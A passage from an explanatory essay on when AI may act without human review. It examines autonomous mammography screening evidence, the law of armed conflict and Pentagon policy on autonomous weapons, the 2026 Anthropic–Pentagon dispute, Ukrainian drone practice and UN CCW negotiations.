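Vara names the PRAIM study as an important part of the evidence. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Vara's software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal, but radiologists read those too. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the group that used the AI, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the programme would still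 have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, compared with 17.6% more when people read everything. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, compared with 2.5% lower when people read everything. As in AITIC, leaving scans unread loses few cancers and lowers recalls.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for the scans tagged normal, so the researchers had to correct for that bias statistically. MedTech Dive notes that Vara paid for the study. The count of 20 is also uncertain. When radiologists read tagged scans in their older software, without AI support, they found 25 cancers among 107,164, nearly twice the rate found with the AI viewer. Automation bias could explain the difference, since radiologists using the AI viewer typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged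 scan and 30 on one with no tag or alert. But they recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women than the other group did, so chance or the choice of which scans to read with AI may explain it just as well.

Reading times from PRAIM help estimate how much radiologist time it would take to find AITIC's 11 cancers. Radiologists spent 39 seconds on an average tagged scan. At that speed, the 39,834 readings in Córdoba would take about 430 hours, or 39 hours for each cancer found. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, so the true figure is probably higher.

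The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported reading, whereas Vara's certificate covers leaving scans unread. AITIC did test leaving scans unread, at least on paper, but it used Transpara, and ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's FDA clearance nor its CE mark covers autonomous use. Nobody has yet published results from a breast screening programme that relied on either system with no one reading the cleared scans.

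Vara attributes its certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks changes in X-ray machines, the condition of the software and each site's daily results. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to having radiologists read every X-ray. The London trial by Kelly and colleagues shows why a site needs a response like this planned in advance.

Some of the signals will be slow, however. ATMON tracks the number of cancers a site finds. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 or 13 cancers. If the software began to clear an extra tenth of those cancers, the site would find about one fewer each month, and the shortfall would take more than two years to stand out from ordinary variation. A change of X-ray machine would show up at once. Vara's announcements don't mention radiologists re-reading a random sample of the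 cleared scans, which would measure the misses directly.

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web. Screening programmes can already buy Vara's system, but whether they may leave scans unread by a person depends on national guidelines, and Vara doesn't expect them to start doing so immediately.

### Why the automated answer is usually "normal"

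ChestLink, Vara and the AITIC strategy all automate one answer, "normal", and pass everything else to a person. Automating this answer can save the most time, because normal images are often the majority. In screening, it is also the answer most likely to be right. A wrong "normal" leaves the patient in roughly the same position as if a radiologist had missed the same finding. None of these systems diagnoses a cancer and schedules surgery. IDx-DR also gives the positive answer without a person, but it only refers those patients to someone who will check.

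Airports use a similar arrangement at automated passport gates. A gate opens if the traveller's face matches the passport photograph, and otherwise the traveller goes to an officer. In each case the system refers uncertain matches to a person, so nobody has to supervise the rest.

A narrow question also makes a model much easier to test. "Is this X-ray normal?" has two answers, and a few thousand images can show how often each is wrong. A model that writes full reports is harder to test. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, estimates in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* that 15% to 20% of reports from generative AI contain invented or unsupported statements, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. When Hong compared four such models, between 5% and 55% of their reports had these errors. In another study, radiologists accepted 64% of 1,500 AI drafts without changes.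 Correcting a bad draft can take longer than writing a new report.

Models have improved since Hong gave those figures in late 2025, and Hong expected the inventions to disappear soon. Regulators are already preparing for software that does more. In June 2026, the FDA granted a Breakthrough Device Designation, which is meant to speed up review, to First Read, software that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). But the drafts are preliminary, and the designation does not allow the product to be sold.

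Radiologists remain divided about going further. In an informal poll at RSNA's 2025 meeting, 68.4% agreed that AI wasn't accurate or reliable enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely on its own, and 31.6% thought it could. Respondents to such polls aren't a random sample, and they have jobs at stake. Hong objects that no legal framework settles who is responsible when software working alone misses something, a problem that better accuracy wouldn't remove.

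Researchers also compared the better-tested systems with people on the same images, and in AITIC they fixed the cut-off and the margin before they saw the results. These practices make it harder for developers to fool themselves, though they don't make a model more accurate. Because of them, the Spanish team had to report a failure on recalls. There are too few of these systems to conclude that any narrow, well-tested model can work alone.

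An army could use most of this approach for the tanks and trucks. An image that the model clears as a truck corresponds to a normal mammogram, and analysts could check all the remaining images. This would require only two or three more reviews a day than the cost-based cut-offs.

Medicine has two advantages that would be harder to copy on the battlefield. The first is that a woman whose cancer the software missed will usually return, at the next screening or with symptoms, so hospitals can eventually count their misses and connect them to the old scans. A tank that the model missed may drive away, and no one will match it to the image. The second is that no one disguises tumours to fool the software, as an enemy may disguise its tanks.

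## Is accuracy enough to justify a weapon that fires without human approval?

With the cost-based cut-offs, two or three images a day score high enough for the model to label them "tank" without review. Each has at least a 99.9% chance of showing a tank. If the label triggers a missile launch, no person has approved that attack, but the commander is still responsible for it under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law.

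### What an attacker has to establish

Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at military targets. An object is a military target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Before firing, attackers must take feasible precautions, including checking what the target is. They must hold fire if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

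A tank is a military objective by nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while in military use, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. A photograph of the outside could look the same in both cases. Recognising tanks is therefore one of the easier legal tasks in targeting.

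A correct label can still lead to an unlawful strike. Suppose 1,000 vehicles score above the upper cut-off, and 999 of them are tanks. Of these, 50 are wrecks, 10 have crews trying to surrender, and 20 stand beside houses where a strike would kill too many civilians. A weapon that fired on every vehicle would make 81 bad strikes, one on a truck mistaken for a tank and 80 on correctly labelled tanks. The 50 strikes on wrecks would mostly waste missiles, but the 30 on surrendering crews and tanks beside houses would probably break the law. A recogniser with a tenth of the errors would prevent only about one of the 81. These numbers are invented, but in a long war the wrecked tanks alone could easily outnumber the trucks mistaken for tanks.

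Developers could train further models to detect wrecks, white flags and nearby civilians. Each model would need its own test, and the rarest cases are the hardest to collect. To show that a model detects 99% of surrendering crews, a tester would need pictures of about 300 of them. A picture alone isn't enough to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the advantage depends on what destroying that tank would achieve at that moment. A strike next door to a family might be lawful if the tank is about to break through a defensive line, but unlawful if it is waiting for repairs.

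### How much doubt the law allows

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. The attacker must also treat an object that civilians normally use, such as a house or a school, as civilian unless they can resolve any doubt about its status.

*2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, notes that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual originally denied that customary law included a presumption that people and objects are protected. The revised manual, quoted in a second Lieber Institute article, requires commanders to make this presumption unless the available information indicates otherwise. According to a third Lieber Institute article, commanders may still attack when they have "some doubt", provided that they decide in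 good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

Neither the treaty nor the manual's rule expresses doubt as a percentage. When the tank model uses the cut-off of 1.28, only about a third of the vehicles it flags are tanks, so a flag alone could hardly overcome the presumption. A 99.9% chance that the vehicle is a tank probably could. Between those extremes, the answer depends on what else the commander can do, which a cut-off fixed in advance can't take into account. If a second drone could take a closer look within a minute, firing at 99% without waiting would be hard to defend. If the vehicle seems about to fire on the commander's own troops, 90% might be enough.

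In the running example, reviewing the two or three highest-scoring images takes at most 90 seconds a day, so it is hard to argue that the check isn't feasible. The reviewer might also notice a white flag or a house next door. For these drones, the duty to take precautions is therefore a strong reason for human approval, even if the model almost never mislabels a truck. The reason is weaker when jamming cuts the video link or an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond.

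### The Pentagon's directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may guide itself to them.

An operator may select a single tank or a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank doesn't count as a selected target. The same recognition model can therefore be part of a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon. A missile is semi-autonomous if the model guides it to a column that an officer has chosen, but autonomous if it searches a valley for any T-72.

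The directive requires realistic tests of both kinds, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers must show that developers can reprogram the software quickly, and the armed services must watch for changes in the environment that require new tests. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times, and the third is a different under secretary at each stage.

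Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks that leave little time to react. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule is sensible because new terrain and disguises cause failures, but it is hard to combine with quick retraining. Developers could retrain the tank model overnight to recognise a new paint pattern, but one analyst would need 25 hours just to label 3,000 trucks for a fresh test.

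The directive sets no accuracy figure. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it requires the standard of testing to reflect the consequences of an unintended attack. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It explicitly rejects avoiding all risk by never attacking.

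As in the earlier calculation, each weapon needs its own figures, because a system that shoots down missiles over an empty sea can tolerate more false alarms than one that hunts tanks near a road. The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish these figures, so outsiders can't tell how many trucks a weapon may mistake for tanks under an "acceptable" level.

The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that both the 2023 version and the one before it leave "appropriate" undefined. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every shot, because the same directive sets out how to approve weapons that fire on their own. A commander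 might exercise the required judgement hours earlier, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

The 2023 wording on autonomy seems to have stayed in force into 2026, since *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for updated definitions in July. Meanwhile, the pressure to use AI has grown. In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt it faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

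### Would fewer mistakes save lives?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could make war less harmful. Russia took this position at a UN meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The statement included no figures. Soldiers do get tired and frightened, though, and the analysts in the Maven comparison were wrong 16% of the time. If soldiers mistake 2% of the trucks they meet for tanks and a weapon mistakes only 1%, replacing the soldiers would halve the number of drivers killed by such mistakes, provided everything else stayed the same.

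The number of attacks would probably rise. An NGA official told Manson that AI has already raised the number of targets the US can hit from under 100 a day to 5,000. If an army makes 100 strikes a day and 2% hit the wrong target, it makes two such mistakes a day. At 5,000 strikes a day, it would have to cut the error rate to 0.04% to keep the number at two. To show a rate that low, a tester would have to check 7,500 strikes or realistic trials and find no errors. More strikes might save lives by shortening the war, but that is a claim about strategy, which a test of the recogniser can't support.

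Someone also has to count the weapon's mistakes. Air Force Times reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% in early 2026 and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. With so few investigators, it would be hard to show that any weapon, autonomous or not, was killing fewer civilians.

Even if a model makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, that doesn't necessarily justify removing the soldier. When there is time for a real second look, the model alone should be compared with the model and soldier together. Suppose the model mistakes one truck in 100 for a tank, the soldier mistakes one in 50, and both must independently identify a tank before anyone fires. If their errors are unrelated, they will both mistake only one truck in 5,000 for a tank. Even if the soldier repeats half of the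 model's mistakes, the rate is one in 200, still half the model's rate alone. However, requiring both to agree will also let more real tanks escape.

The case for letting a weapon fire without human approval is much stronger when there is no time for a person to approve each shot and no civilians are present. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

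Such places are safer because of the base rate. Suppose the first section's model, whose precision was only 32%, operates in an area with 500 tanks and five trucks. It flags 450 tanks and, on average, half a truck, so its precision is 99.9%. Choosing the area raised precision more than most improvements to the model could, but the weapon's safety now depends on someone being right about who is there. If 500 trucks full of refugees arrive, the same model will flag about 50 of the trucks.

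### What Anthropic refused

One can accept that reliable autonomous weapons might save lives and still object that current AI isn't reliable enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in a February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract restricted the military's use of its Claude models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Claude had built-in safeguards against both. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for any lawful purpose".

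*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said on 26 February that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, they couldn't be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

The Pentagon had given Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to drop the limits. Otherwise it might cancel a $200 million contract or label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop companies that work with the military from using Anthropic's technology. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called Amodei a liar who wanted personal control of the US military. The department had also said publicly that it did not intend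 to remove humans from targeting decisions.

Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its final offer. The war with Iran began the day after the deadline. In March, Air Force Times described Claude as part of the Maven Smart System, where it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official programme and pushed every military branch to adopt it by September.

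Michael's reply was about who should decide, and he did not address reliability. His argument has some merit, because elected governments normally decide how armies fight. But a supplier can reasonably refuse to let customers use a product in ways it believes are unsafe. The Pentagon's assurance was also weaker than the limit the Pentagon wanted to remove. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" could include them, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

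Amodei's argument was about frontier models such as Claude, so it can't establish how reliable a purpose-built tank recogniser is. The recogniser does one narrow task, which makes it much easier to test than a model that soldiers can ask almost anything.

General models can also classify pictures, and a tester can evaluate them on that task like any other classifier. A good result wouldn't show that the model can also rank targets or judge whether a strike is legal. Amodei's claim describes the models of early 2026. Unlike an objection in principle, it could stop being true as models improve, so the tests are worth repeating.

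### Objections that better accuracy can't remove

Some opponents would reject an autonomous weapon even if it never mistook a truck for a tank. The campaign Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at UN talks, that responsibility and accountability are possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons.

Suppose an army honestly tests its recognition model, estimates that it mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a tank, and approves it for use in a weapon that fires without human approval. For every 1,000 trucks that pass, the weapon will kill about one driver, even if everyone follows the procedure. If an operator had to approve each strike, investigators could at least ask whether the operator had checked the target properly.

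Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, answered this objection at a CSIS panel in March. Air Force Times quotes Gibson saying that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible", rather than a machine or a software engineer. Holding the commander responsible is reasonable if the commander knew the error rate and chose where to use the weapon, but less convincing if the weapon fails in a way that no test revealed.

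Human approval alone doesn't ensure accountability either. The law tolerates some honest mistakes, so an operator who looked carefully and got it wrong may not be to blame. An operator approving hundreds of labels in a hurry may also be blamed for errors that were almost impossible to catch. The accountability argument therefore supports giving people enough time and information to refuse a strike more than it supports approval as such. An army could also provide some accountability by recording which official accepted the test results, the cut-off and the area of use.

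Better procedures do less to answer the argument from human dignity. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of an ICRC meeting, lists the loss of human dignity among the main arguments against these weapons, alongside loss of human agency and erosion of moral responsibility. On this view, killing someone should involve another person's decision, so letting a pattern match settle it would be wrong even if the recogniser were perfect.

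One difficulty for the dignity argument is that soldiers have long used artillery to kill people they can't see. A defender of the argument can reply that someone still chose each target, but that choice may have involved little thought about any individual. Another difficulty is that if an autonomous weapon killed ten fewer civilians a year than soldiers did, rejecting it for the sake of dignity would mean accepting ten more deaths. Some people would accept that, just as some oppose torture even if it might save lives. Measuring the weapon's accuracy can establish how many more people would die without it, but not whether protecting dignity justifies those deaths.

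The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Tanks have crews, so the risk of error justifies this distinction better than human dignity alone does. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

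### What Ukrainian drone makers leave to the operator

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones for use at the front. He told Air Force Times that the drones strike only on an operator's command, to protect civilians. All the other Ukrainian drone companies the paper interviewed also leave the final decision to an operator.

Matviyuk added that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An operator can find many targets the software would miss, so keeping the operator is useful for military as well as humanitarian reasons.

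An operator's final decision may still come some time before the strike. With terminal guidance, an operator selects a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the video link. Without that link, the operator can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. The software might also lose a tank behind smoke and lock on to a truck. Under the US directive, the drone is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Terminal guidance is therefore compatible with what the companies told the paper, but an operator's approval doesn't guarantee that the drone will hit the approved vehicle.

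Evidence of fuller autonomy is less clear. The Russian mannequins meant to distract drones that use machine vision suggest that Russia expects software to influence where those drones go, but they don't show that the drones attack without a command. The companies' statements are also limited evidence, since a manufacturer may not know how every military unit uses its products and has a reason to give a reassuring answer.

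The companies don't see the operator's role as permanent. Matviyuk supports using people "less and less" to fly drones, and thinks autonomous targeting works well in large offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged. The ICRC sees a wider trend towards fewer limits on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and what they target.

### The rules governments agreed to draft

On 21 November 2026, a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments will not decide whether the rules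 are binding until the experts have written them.

The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have a text to write, but any member state can still block a treaty.

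The draft CCW GGE LAWS *Rolling Text* (2025) included the duties to distinguish civilian from military targets and to take precautions, along with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 the group agreed on elements for a future instrument, including requirements on human judgement, risk reduction and accountability. Austria complained at the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

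The draft that the ICRC reviewed in August required that weapons be tested in realistic and varied conditions, and that they identify and select targets in an "adequately predictable and reliable" way. Like the Pentagon's "acceptable levels", that wording leaves someone else to set the error rate. The draft also no longer included a clause that limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Without it, a state could use an autonomous weapon to attack the bus in the ICRC's example, as long as it believed that the attack met the general rules of war.
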